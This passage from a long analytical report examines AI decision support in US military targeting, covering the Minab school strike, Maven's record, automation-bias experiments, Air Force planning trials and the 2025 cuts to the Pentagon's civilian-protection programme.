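A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. By mid-March, officials were telling reporters that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. An Air Force general from outside Central Command led the full investigation and submitted a report in April. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to withhold the report until after the elections. Both houses of Congress were then considering provisions to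 force its release. As far as is publicly known, the Pentagon had not released it by early December.

The delay matters to people still choosing targets. Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the investigators' interviews, although the material could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the findings needed more work because the failures went back years. The need for more work might justify withholding a verdict on blame, but it is a poor reason not to tell other targeting staff which databases fail to exchange information.

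### The case that software could have caught it

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. The evidence was public: satellite images showed changes over time, and online listings named the school. Software can compare images and search listings for every site on a target list without getting tired. Human reviewers would normally have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and could have asked for computer analysis of the images if they noticed an anomaly. The analysis most likely to reveal the school therefore depended on reviewers, who were more likely to miss it, first noticing something wrong.

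Targeting experts have proposed the reverse order, in which software compares every target with public sources such as Google Maps and a person reviews whatever it flags. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets have become civilian sites, and that the software flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag about 59 targets, nine or ten of them correctly. Flags this unreliable would not justify firing, but they would be well worth checking. At half an hour each, reviewing all 59 would take one person about 30 hours.

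Palantir has built a check like this since the strike. According to a person familiar with the work, Maven can now recheck the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify a target, and it has already caught some anomalies. This is decent evidence that such a check was technically possible, but it does not show how often the new check misses a school, and no outsider has published a test. Places with little online presence would be harder to catch, and an enemy who knew about the check could list a barracks as a school.

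There is a convincing case that software could have flagged this error, because public information would have exposed it. But if Cohen's sources are right, commanders in the Minab case bypassed simpler warnings because they were in a hurry, and they could bypass better ones for the same reason. A flag would protect a school more reliably if it removed the site from the strike list until a named person recorded why it was still a military target.

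### Maven's first years in Somalia

Supporters of Maven also argue that it makes targeting more accurate in general. Shabibi (2026) tested this against an earlier campaign in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars. Civilian harm in Somalia increased after the system arrived, and Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced it.

American special forces began using Maven's algorithms at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Developers had trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi has to compare the periods before and after that date because the US military keeps secret which strikes the algorithms assisted.

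A rise in civilian deaths between two periods is weak evidence that Maven caused it. In March 2017, nine months before Maven's arrival, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, which could have raised civilian deaths with or without new software. Total deaths also depend on the number of strikes. Maven's algorithms could have made each strike more accurate while helping commanders find more people to attack. If a force carries out twice as many strikes and each kills 25% fewer civilians on average, total civilian deaths still rise by half.

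The analysis is stronger as a reply to the claim that Maven protected civilians. If the system had sharply reduced errors and nothing else had changed, civilian harm should have fallen. Maven's supporters now have to show that other changes hid the benefit. They would need to compare strikes that used the algorithms with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules of engagement, and count how many in each group killed civilians. The Pentagon has the records to make this comparison.

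A case from Syria suggests how better detection could increase harm. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat, who said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press, lost an arm. Both friends died. If his account is right, the software was better than the observers at detection, the first step of the targeting sequence, and the failure came in identifying the vehicle. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

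## Experiments with machine advice on who is a threat

To study how well people catch a machine's mistakes, psychologists have asked them to judge a picture, look at the machine's answer and then judge the picture again. The researchers know the right answer and record both judgements, so they can count how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

### Matching faces with a machine's help

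Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people in the United States 78 pairs of unfamiliar faces. Half of the pairs were two photographs of the same person. Each pair stayed on screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants then said whether they had seen one person or two, and how sure they were. Next they saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system and could change their own. They had no deadline for answering, but could not look at the faces again.

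The researchers had run the pairs through a real neural network, which got all 78 right. They then reversed its answer on six of the pairs it had been least sure about, two for each viewing time. That made the simulated system right 92.3% of the time, and they told participants this figure.

Advice raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. The last column below shows how much the number of right answers fell after participants saw the system's advice on the six pairs it got wrong.

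| Viewing time | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Answers changed | Right answers lost to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31% |

The advice restored more than half of the accuracy that participants lost through haste. They relied on the system more when they had seen the faces only briefly, which was sensible because their own judgement was worse then.

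Hua and colleagues also expected hurried participants to accept more of the system's errors. The results were in that direction, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with only two errors per viewing time the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version with an easier face test showed the same general pattern but no significant effects, so even the finding that haste increases reliance needs to be replicated.

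### How review can make a good system worse

By using their own judgement, participants scored about 13 percentage points below the 92.3% they would have scored by always copying the system. In 1,000 pairs, the system alone would make 77 mistakes. By a rough estimate from the published counts, participants would correct about 20 of those but wrongly overrule the system on about 155 other pairs, leaving roughly 210 mistakes.

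Participants were poor at telling good advice from bad. They switched to the system's answer about half the time when they had first been wrong and the system was right, and about four times in ten when they had first been right and the system was wrong.

Participants were much more likely to switch to the system's answer when they felt unsure of their own. Those who had been guessing switched in 30% of trials when the system was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who had felt "definitely" sure switched in 6.7% of trials in both cases. The "definite" first answers were right 74% of the time, compared with 57% for guesses, but they were still right less often than the system's.

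A commander with a system like this could reduce total mistakes by removing the human reviewers, but nobody would then catch the 20 errors they corrected. The total also counts every mistake equally. If a reviewer wrongly cancels a strike on a weapons store, the commander can usually attack it later, whereas a wrongly approved strike on a school is irreversible. Review that lowers average accuracy can still be worthwhile if most of the mistakes it adds are the less harmful kind.

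### West Point cadets and the public

In the study by Kahn and colleagues, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They had learned to compare the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the cadets could change theirs. The researchers chose at random whether the advice would be right. They described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested.

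The comparison group was 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. They came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). In the table, "easy" trials are those in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
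|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easy trials where it was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right, as a share of all easy trials with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Switched after any advice (first published figure) | 23% | 14% |
| Switched after any advice (second published figure) | 11.6% | 6.5% |

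The top two rows describe the same behaviour, but the first also counts trials in which the advice was right, so there was no wrong answer to follow. Kahn and colleagues do not explain why they give two different rates for switching overall. Cadets switched less on every measure.

They call the third row algorithm aversion and conclude that people rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The trial counts do not support this conclusion. The 702 members of the public completed 3,510 easy trials, and AI advice should have appeared in four-ninths of them, or 1,560. The analysis covers 1,592, so it must include trials in which the advice confirmed the person's answer. Someone who was right, heard that they were right and kept their answer would count as averse to algorithms, so the true rate of rejecting right advice could be much lower.

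The finding about wrong advice is sounder, though it may understate the effect, because people can switch to a wrong answer only if they started with the right one. In practice rounds, the public identified 52% of aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and cadets identified 77%. If both groups did as well in the main test as in practice, members of the public gave up about 35% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and cadets about 11%.

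The cadets' better performance is harder to explain. They knew more about AI and were more sceptical that it is more accurate than people, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped. Cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, but they still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when AI tools had become much more familiar. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. However, willingness to follow an AI system might. The cadets were also mostly men, came from one country's army, and volunteered for a small amount of course credit.

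### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested advice that contained no information. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight pictures of possible targets, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian, for 0.65 seconds apiece. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

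The researchers reminded participants that a mistake could kill children, and the robot introduced itself as fallible. But when the robot disagreed with their threat identifications, 135 people in a laboratory reversed them 58% of the time, and 423 people online did so 67% of the time. Accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen. A plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box was almost as persuasive as a talking humanoid.

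Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and nobody told them whether those answers were right. If the robot had been right 90% of the time, they should have followed it. Their only clue that its advice was random was how often it disagreed with them. A person who is right 72% of the time would disagree with a 90% accurate adviser in about 4 trials out of 12, while the random robot disagreed in about 6, a difference few people would notice. The experiments show that people assume an unfamiliar machine is competent, but they are weaker evidence that people ignore signs of incompetence.

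Participants also became about 16 percentage points more confident when the robot happened to agree with them, although its agreement gave them no new information.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an experiment with 81 trainee military officers in Australia. The trainees watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds each and decided whether to shoot a person who approached friendly soldiers. Some scenes carried labels like those that object recognition software adds to video, and some of the labels were false. Neither true nor false labels significantly changed how often the trainees made the right decision.

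If the estimates come from a standard logistic model, they imply that officers viewing the clearer version of one set of scenes decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person held a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when he held a camera. A correct label should have prevented many of the false alarms when he held a camera.

Dobos and colleagues had warned the officers that labels might be wrong, which may have led the officers to ignore every label. The officers could also watch the person throughout, while the drone players had only a memory of a symbol. Together with the face-matching results, this suggests that people rely on a machine most when their own evidence is poor. An analyst who has a name from Lavender and no other information about the man is closer to the drone players' position. But 81 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the labels.

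### Four seconds to order a strike

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues gave 36 Belgian cadets and officers 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a drone strike. In half of the trials, the participants first saw an AI recommendation. They attacked in 96% of cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% where it was clearly wrong, and 60% of the hard cases, which set a military advantage against likely harm to civilians. The researchers reported no differences between the two deadlines or between decisions with and without AI.

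An unchanged share of attacks is weak evidence that participants resisted the machine, because the share can stay the same when people copy advice to strike in some cases and to hold back in others. But participants did feel less responsible with AI, rating their responsibility at 69 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 75 when they decided alone. They also rated it slightly lower with 4 seconds to decide than with 15.

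A related preprint, *Split-Second Decisions*, provides a better test because some of the AI suggestions in it were obviously wrong. The cadets and officers who took part made the wrong choice more often when the AI recommended it, but a short deadline did not increase this effect. The hard cases have no agreed answer, and five officers who judged them beforehand chose to attack only 20% of the time.

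Haste did make people worse at catching a machine's errors in an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, described by Salatino and colleagues. Participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions with automated advice, and they noticed fewer of its errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Checking the advice meant comparing several vehicles, and a deadline can cut that comparison short. An obviously wrong order to bomb takes little time to recognise, which may explain why haste mattered less in the Belgian research.

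Advice can also change how people weigh the harms of a decision. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 American cadets work with a humanoid robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answers. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive. When the same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again.

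No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers only because the researchers kept asking. Still, the result suggests that a decision support system could lower an officer's threshold for firing by presenting civilian deaths as the smaller loss, even if it provides no evidence about the target.

### Training people to trust a machine the right amount

A person with calibrated trust relies on a machine as much as its accuracy warrants. Teaching people a little about AI may not produce calibrated trust. Kahn and colleagues liken the pattern in the 9,000-person survey to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. On this view, a short course could make officers more willing to follow a system before they know enough to question it. Most respondents knew very little about AI, and only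 25 of the 9,000 answered both test questions on it correctly.

The cadets did usefully give more weight to advice when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested. They then switched their answers 8.5% of the time, compared with 4.6% when they were told testing was still under way. The public switched about equally often in both cases. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Paying attention to a system's test record helps only if the record is accurate and covers the task in hand. Some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven to flag stale intelligence, although its maker said that was not Maven's job.

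Giving people an accurate figure for a system's reliability is not enough either. Hua and colleagues told participants that the system was right 92.3% of the time, but the participants still overruled it far too often. In earlier research that Hua's team cites, people who trusted automation more got better results from a face recognition system, but the same trust would do harm with a bad system. Kahn's team cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Reviewers of a very good system rarely see it fail, so they get little practice at recognising its mistakes.

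Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set time before they see advice, or showing it only when they ask. A similar approach reduced over-reliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in the drone game had chosen an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Feedback might help more, but none of these experiments trained people on a long series of cases in which they learned each time whether the machine had been right. Kahneman and Klein considered this kind of practice necessary for sound intuition.

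### Speed and error in US Air Force trials

The US Air Force has compared people with machines in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The trials tested planning rather than identification. Teams had to work out which weapons to use and how to attack, given the targets and the available forces.

| Trial | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
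| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans workable | Under a minute, with 97% workable for the best tools |

Accounts of accuracy in DASH 2 differ. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the machines' plans would not have worked, and in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) he describes subtle mistakes, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) puts the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Both accounts may be right, since people also produce many plans that would fail.

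In DASH 3, which Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best tools were much faster than people and much more often right. However, this result compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Air Force training also does not usually cover the scenario used, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), which probably put the people at a disadvantage. Staff had to add the effects of weather by hand.

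Two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 options at one minute each would take a person 100 hours. Commanders need only one good plan per problem, so nobody has to check them all. But then either software or a person skimming the options selects which ones to check properly, and skimming misses subtle errors.

The Air Force held a larger trial in May 2026. Its director, Colonel John Ohlund, said early results again showed much faster decisions, while analysis continued (Host, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, 2026). A later sprint put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew and measured the crew's workload (ExecutiveGov, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).

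These trials are good evidence that software can save planners time, but they provide no evidence that it reduces misidentification, because a tactically perfect plan can still send a missile to a school wrongly listed as a factory.

### Combining independent judgements

A person and a machine can judge separately, without the person seeing the machine's answer, and a fixed rule can then combine their judgements. Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which combining the separate decisions of people and face recognition algorithms worked better than either alone.

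Arithmetic shows when combining a person's judgement with a system's should improve accuracy. If the two judgements are independent, their odds multiply when they agree and divide when they disagree. A system that is right 92.3% of the time gives odds of 12 to 1 in favour of its answer. A person who feels "definitely" sure, and is right 74% of the time, gives odds of 2.8 to 1. If they disagree, the system's answer is still favoured by more than 4 to 1. When each gives only a yes or a no, the best rule in that experiment is therefore to follow the system every time.

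People become useful when the system also reports its confidence. If it is only 60% confident about a difficult pair, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, a person who is sure of the opposite answer outweighs it by almost 2 to 1. The participants saw only the words "same" or "different", so they could not know when their own judgement was most needed.

Real gains would be smaller than this calculation suggests, because people and software tend to get the same cases wrong. The published counts imply that participants' first answers were right only about 44% of the time on the six pairs the system got wrong, compared with 65% overall.

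The choice of rule also affects which kind of mistake becomes more common in decisions to fire. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 10,000 contacts are hostile. The warning system from the first section flags 95% of the hostile contacts and 5% of the harmless ones, while an operator working alone would recognise 80% of the hostile contacts and mistake 20% of the harmless ones for threats.

| Rule for firing | Hostile contacts hit | Harmless contacts hit |
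|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 95 | 495 |
| Operator alone | 80 | 1,980 |
| Both must judge the contact hostile, separately | 76 | 99 |
| Operator sees the flag first and drops 40% of objections | 84 | 257 |
| Either judgement is enough | 99 | 2,376 |

Requiring separate judgements from the software and the operator cuts false alarms by four-fifths, even though the operator is much less accurate. If the operator sees the software's flag first and defers to it as often as the face-matching participants did, false alarms rise from 99 to 257.

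However, misses rise from 5 with the software alone to 24 when both must agree. Requiring agreement does best of all the rules in the table if a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, but the software alone does best if a miss is 99 times as bad. Requiring two separate judgements is therefore better suited to targets that can wait than to an incoming missile.

The rule also needs two sources of evidence, which most of the reviewers at Minab did not have.

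## The Pentagon's civilian protection staff, 2022 to 2026

In August 2022, a year after the Kabul drone strike, the US Department of Defense adopted a plan to give targeting staff better information about civilians and more reason to question their identification of a target. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had ordered the work that January. The department's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) set 11 objectives, divided into 133 actions, the last of which was scheduled for September 2025. It called for an initial 166 full-time posts, including 16 for US Central Command. Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, cut most of the staff in 2025, before the department had fully met any of the objectives.

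### What the plan added to a strike decision

| Part | Work | Error it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian harm officers inside commands | Bring risks to civilians into planning and coordinate the other specialists | Commanders hear of a risk too late to change the plan |
| Civilian environment teams | Map the people, buildings and services around possible targets | Staff have a wrong or outdated idea of what a building is or who is near it |
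| Red teams | Challenge a target's identification | Confirmation bias |
| Harm assessment cells | Examine reports of civilian deaths after a strike | Mistakes go unnoticed and happen again |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | Train staff, study past incidents and advise commands | Each command has to learn the same lessons for itself |
| Common database | Keep strike records and reports of harm together | Nobody can see patterns across incidents |

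Each command's civilian environment team would eventually have an intelligence analyst, a civil engineer, an urban planner and a specialist in the local population. The department also intended to add the kind of information these teams work with to MIDB and MARS, the databases behind American target lists. This plan addressed a gap that later proved deadly, since an analyst's 2019 remarks about the Minab site never reached MIDB.

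Red teams were to act as a "devil's advocate" throughout targeting. Commands also had to train people to recognise confirmation bias and publish a positive identification policy covering how sure staff should be of a target's location and function. At Minab, the target's function was misidentified, although its location was correct. A red team that sees only the target's file can criticise its reasoning but may be unable to tell that the file is out of date, so it also needs the environment team's separate evidence.

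The database was to include strikes even when nobody had reported harm. Investigators mostly study strikes that went wrong, so they cannot tell how often the same kind of evidence led to a correct identification. With records of both, the centre's analysts could have compared error rates, for example between strikes based on drone video alone and strikes supported by a second source.

### Work done before a crisis

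Looking again at a target takes time, and a real attacker may strike in the meantime. Using information that staff gathered months earlier avoids that risk. In the checkpoint example from the first section, twelve soldiers face a car that they think has a 30% chance of carrying a bomb and otherwise carries a family of four. If they fire at once, the average loss is 2.8 lives. If they look again through the better camera, and half of real attackers arrive while they look, the average loss is about 2.3. If they already had equally good information, it would be about 0.6.

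A team can record in advance what buildings are used for, even though it can't research every car. The Kabul analysts suspected that an aid organisation's office was receiving supplies for an attack. The plan mentioned adding the locations of humanitarian organisations to the targeting databases. If that office had been listed, analysts could have found the innocent explanation within minutes, even with no Americans on the streets outside the airport.

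Starting early also gives staff more time to check buildings. If checking one building took half an hour, checking 1,000 would take 500 hours. The four people the plan initially assigned to Central Command's environment and red teams would need twelve and a half ten-hour days to do it. Even a fully staffed command could not have finished these checks in the last few days before the war with Iran. It could have done many of them in the preceding year and then rechecked only the places that had changed.

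Maps of civilian life also go out of date, so preparing them saves time in a crisis only if somebody keeps them current. A team that mapped Minab in 2012 and never returned would have missed the school.

### Required and customary reviews

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), an instruction for all the armed forces, turned much of the plan into standing policy. It requires them to follow the law of war, consider civilian harm at every step of planning and targeting, and assess harm their operations may have caused. The priority staff give to civilian protection must be "consistent with mission objectives and other practical considerations", which leaves commanders considerable discretion.

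*Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) describes specialists reviewing individual targets by watching who went in and out of a building, counting the civilians nearby and asking whether a smaller bomb would do. Officials involved in the Minab investigation told the Los Angeles Times that such a review was not mandatory, though it had become routine. They said it was not done at Minab partly because of staff cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the specialists out of planning and operations.

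The plan treated red teaming as a continuous activity and only "at times" as a deliberate step in targeting. A reasonable argument for this flexibility is that a crew facing an incoming missile has no time for someone to challenge its judgement. But officers in a hurry are likely to drop optional steps first, even when the target is a building that could be struck a day later.

### The cuts of 2025

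Shortly after taking office, Hegseth asked senior commanders to choose among three options: cut the programme's staff by 65%, keep only a small central office, or abolish the programme. According to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), nine commanders chose the 65% cut, the option that preserved the most of it. The heads of the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three options and asked to keep the full programme. Central Command wrote that it wanted to keep all 16 of its staff and needed at least nine to function.

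The published staffing figures differ.

| Account | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| ProPublica, whole programme | A little under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Fadel and Bowman, whole programme | More than 150 | About two dozen |
| Los Angeles Times, several teams | Not given | Fewer than 20, a cut of roughly 90% |
| ProPublica, Central Command | 16 | 1 |
| Los Angeles Times, Central Command | 10 | 1 |

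The two starting figures for Central Command may both be right, because the Los Angeles Times may have counted only the posts at headquarters. The 2022 plan had 16 posts, ten at the command's headquarters and six with its subordinate commands, such as its naval and air forces. On either count, only one person remained when American forces attacked more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Spending half an hour checking each target would have taken that person more than 50 ten-hour days.

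### What the inspector general found

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published its evaluation of the plan in May 2026. It found that by February 2025 the department had hired specialists, opened the centre, issued the 2023 instruction and rewritten its targeting doctrine. It rated seven of the 11 objectives "mostly complete" and four "partially complete", although its appendix lists six as mostly complete and five as partially complete.

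An objective counted as "mostly complete" if more than half of its actions did, and an action counted as "mostly complete" if more than half of the responsible organisations had finished or were on track. In principle, an objective could therefore earn the label with little more than a quarter of the work finished or on track. Only three of ten combatant commands could show that they had at least partly addressed the civilian environment in their operational plans.

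Some of the problems began before Hegseth arrived. At least 14 parts of the department struggled to hire and train qualified people. The steering committee of senior officials overseeing the plan did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024. It also relied on a tracking tool that one Pentagon official called incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disputed these criticisms and said it had checked commands' progress against documents.

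The objective on misidentification was only partly complete. The Joint Staff had added standard terms for confidence throughout its doctrine, but doctrine is only advisory. It had also not set the level of confidence officers need for positive identification, so two commands could use the same terms but have different thresholds for firing.

In February 2025 Pentagon policy officials and the Army separately proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the centre. Hegseth had announced no formal decision by April 2026, but much of the programme had already stopped:

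- The steering committee held its last known meeting in December 2024.
- Commands lost many of their specialists or gave them other jobs, and the centre lost staff and leaders.
- The Army stopped funding the database, which the department had planned to start using on 1 October 2025.
- The Army also stopped paying red team instructors. It had reopened its red team school only in August 2023.

One official said that a command had largely got rid of its civilian protection staff and duties by March 2025. Another did not want to commit resources to a programme that might soon change. A proposal to cut the programme halted much of the work without a formal order.

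The database may have been further from working than its planned opening date suggests. In the same evaluation, the inspector general reports that users who tested it found it unusable, so the Army would have had to fix it before the military could use it. The Intercept (2026) notes that the military could have used such a database to verify reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, which the commander of the Iran war said he had no means to corroborate.

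A former head of harm assessments at the centre called the evaluation a "whitewash" that played down the damage to the programme. Just Security reports concern about the inspector general's political independence, because the administration had dismissed the previous one and the successor had earlier ties to the administration. But it adds that many of the findings agree with research that CIVIC did under the previous administration. The evidence of stopped meetings and ended funding is also specific enough that the department could easily have rebutted it if it were false.

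### Reasons for the cuts

Current and former officials told ProPublica that Hegseth considered the focus on civilians "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". He later told generals and admirals that there would be no more "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The Army's civilian leadership gave a different reason in a February 2025 memo, calling the programme redundant.

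Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, gives a fuller argument about restrictions in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. He says that commanders then could not drop a bomb without approval from the four-star general running Central Command, and that the rules once led them to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He asks how many people died as a result. In 2015, planners of attacks on Islamic State in Syria told him that approval could take more than 45 days for some targets because they had to be certain that no civilian would be harmed.

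Delay does harm people, and its victims are harder to count than the people a bomb kills. But Deptula's examples predate the 2022 plan by years, and they concern who may approve a strike and how much risk to bystanders is acceptable. Stricter rules on these matters raise the threshold for firing, which spares some civilians and some enemies. Specialists who find out what a building is used for can help commanders tell the two apart, and so spare civilians without sparing enemies. Deptula himself welcomes software that gives planners better information about civilians.

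Reviews can still delay attacks on sound targets. If a red team wrongly objected to 5% of them, it would hold up about 50 in every 1,000. Some of those might be mobile launchers that fire before the staff resolve the objection. That risk justifies exempting urgent targets from a full review, or giving reviewers a deadline, but it is a weak reason to remove reviewers from planned attacks on buildings.

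Deptula also argues that counterinsurgency methods would not suit a war with China, where commanders might attack thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. He expects the most valuable targets to be leaders in deep bunkers, away from civilians. A defence official replied in the same article that relying on speed puts civilians at much higher risk, and that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course. The Minab base was a fixed military site in a war between states, yet it had a school next door. In a very large war, commanders cannot examine every target individually once fighting starts, which makes maps made beforehand more valuable. The Pentagon had commissioned *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024) to help it prepare for that kind of war.

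Software may let fewer people do more of this work. Palantir has demonstrated a tool that searches for schools, hospitals and homes within a chosen distance of a target. Every search includes the no-strike list, which can be out of date, and users decide which other sources to add. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining staff's work. Either tool could save hours of reading, but people must still keep the lists current and decide what to do about a match.

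### Evidence from an unfinished programme

The best evidence that the programme helped comes from the commanders who used it. Central Command told Hegseth's staff that the programme had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal", and that losing it would increase the risk of misidentification. Officials told the Daily Herald that specialists had joined attack planning and even some strike teams in the Middle East and Africa. Central Command's chief, General Michael Kurilla, had asked for the specialists to take part in targeting, according to two people familiar with his comments.

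These officers had little to gain by defending a programme that their new superior disliked, and they were responsible for winning battles as well as protecting civilians, so their support is more persuasive than an advocacy group's. It is still testimony from people defending their own staff, and none of them has published a count of the strikes that a specialist corrected or stopped.

In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some officials carrying out the plan did not know what would count as an improvement. It recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures for judging the plan's effects, which could have provided better evidence, but the Pentagon disagreed with the recommendation.

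Civilian deaths after the cuts do not show what effect the cuts had, because Hegseth also loosened the rules, and the campaigns in Yemen and Iran differed from those of the preceding years in their targets and pace. The American air campaign in Yemen in the spring of 2025 killed 153 civilians, most of them in two strikes, and wounded 243. The Minab strike in Iran followed in 2026. In an April 2026 letter, published by the Office of Senator Luján (2026), Democratic senators called a series of incidents in Iran "preventable tragedies" and pointed to the cuts. The Los Angeles Times considers it unclear whether a specialist review would have raised enough questions about the Minab site.

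A low count of confirmed civilian deaths would be poor evidence of the true number if few staff were left to investigate, because a case that is never reviewed cannot be confirmed. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper told Congress that his command had received a few dozen allegations of civilian casualties in Iran and had linked only Minab to an American strike. Fadel and Bowman report that Bowman's sources think scores of incidents deserve at least an initial review, though many involve Israeli strikes.

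Commands could test the specialists' work by giving them a sample of targets that includes some sites known to have changed use, then counting how many of those sites they identify and how many sound targets they wrongly question. Commands could also log each objection specialists raise in real operations, what the commander did about it and what later evidence showed. Either record would be more informative than comparing the death tolls of different wars.

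### What the law still requires

Congress has imposed duties on the department through two statutes. The first requires a senior civilian official to develop a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it. Among other things, the policy must provide for sharing lessons and give the public a way to report harm. The second requires the defence secretary to operate the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and sets out the centre's tasks. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the requirement for the centre, but the inspector general confirmed a year later that both laws still applied.

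Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, maintains that the department complies because it has named the official and the centre still has full-time staff. The DoD Office of Inspector General rejected this argument because the official must also make sure the policy works and the centre must perform its assigned tasks. The unfinished database alone would have supported three of the centre's nine purposes set by law. The inspector general concluded only that the department "may not comply" with its own policy and asked for a plan to ensure it did, which Colby considered unnecessary.

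Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* quotes Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, telling the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now". Ten Democratic lawmakers led by Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Hegseth to preserve the programme in July 2026.

By then Colby had proposed bringing part of it back. Under his April 2026 memo, the Pentagon would fund 70 full-time posts, let every regional command rebuild a team, and move the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. The 70 posts equal about 35% of the former staff, the same share that the mildest option in Hegseth's 2025 poll would have kept. The commanders again gave their support, but Hegseth had not yet signed the memo at the end of August.

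As ProPublica describes the memo, Colby justified the 70 posts by the need to investigate harm, report to Congress and pay people whom American forces had injured, all of which happens after a strike. The rebuilt teams could also check targets beforehand, but a commander in a hurry could still skip that review if it stays optional.

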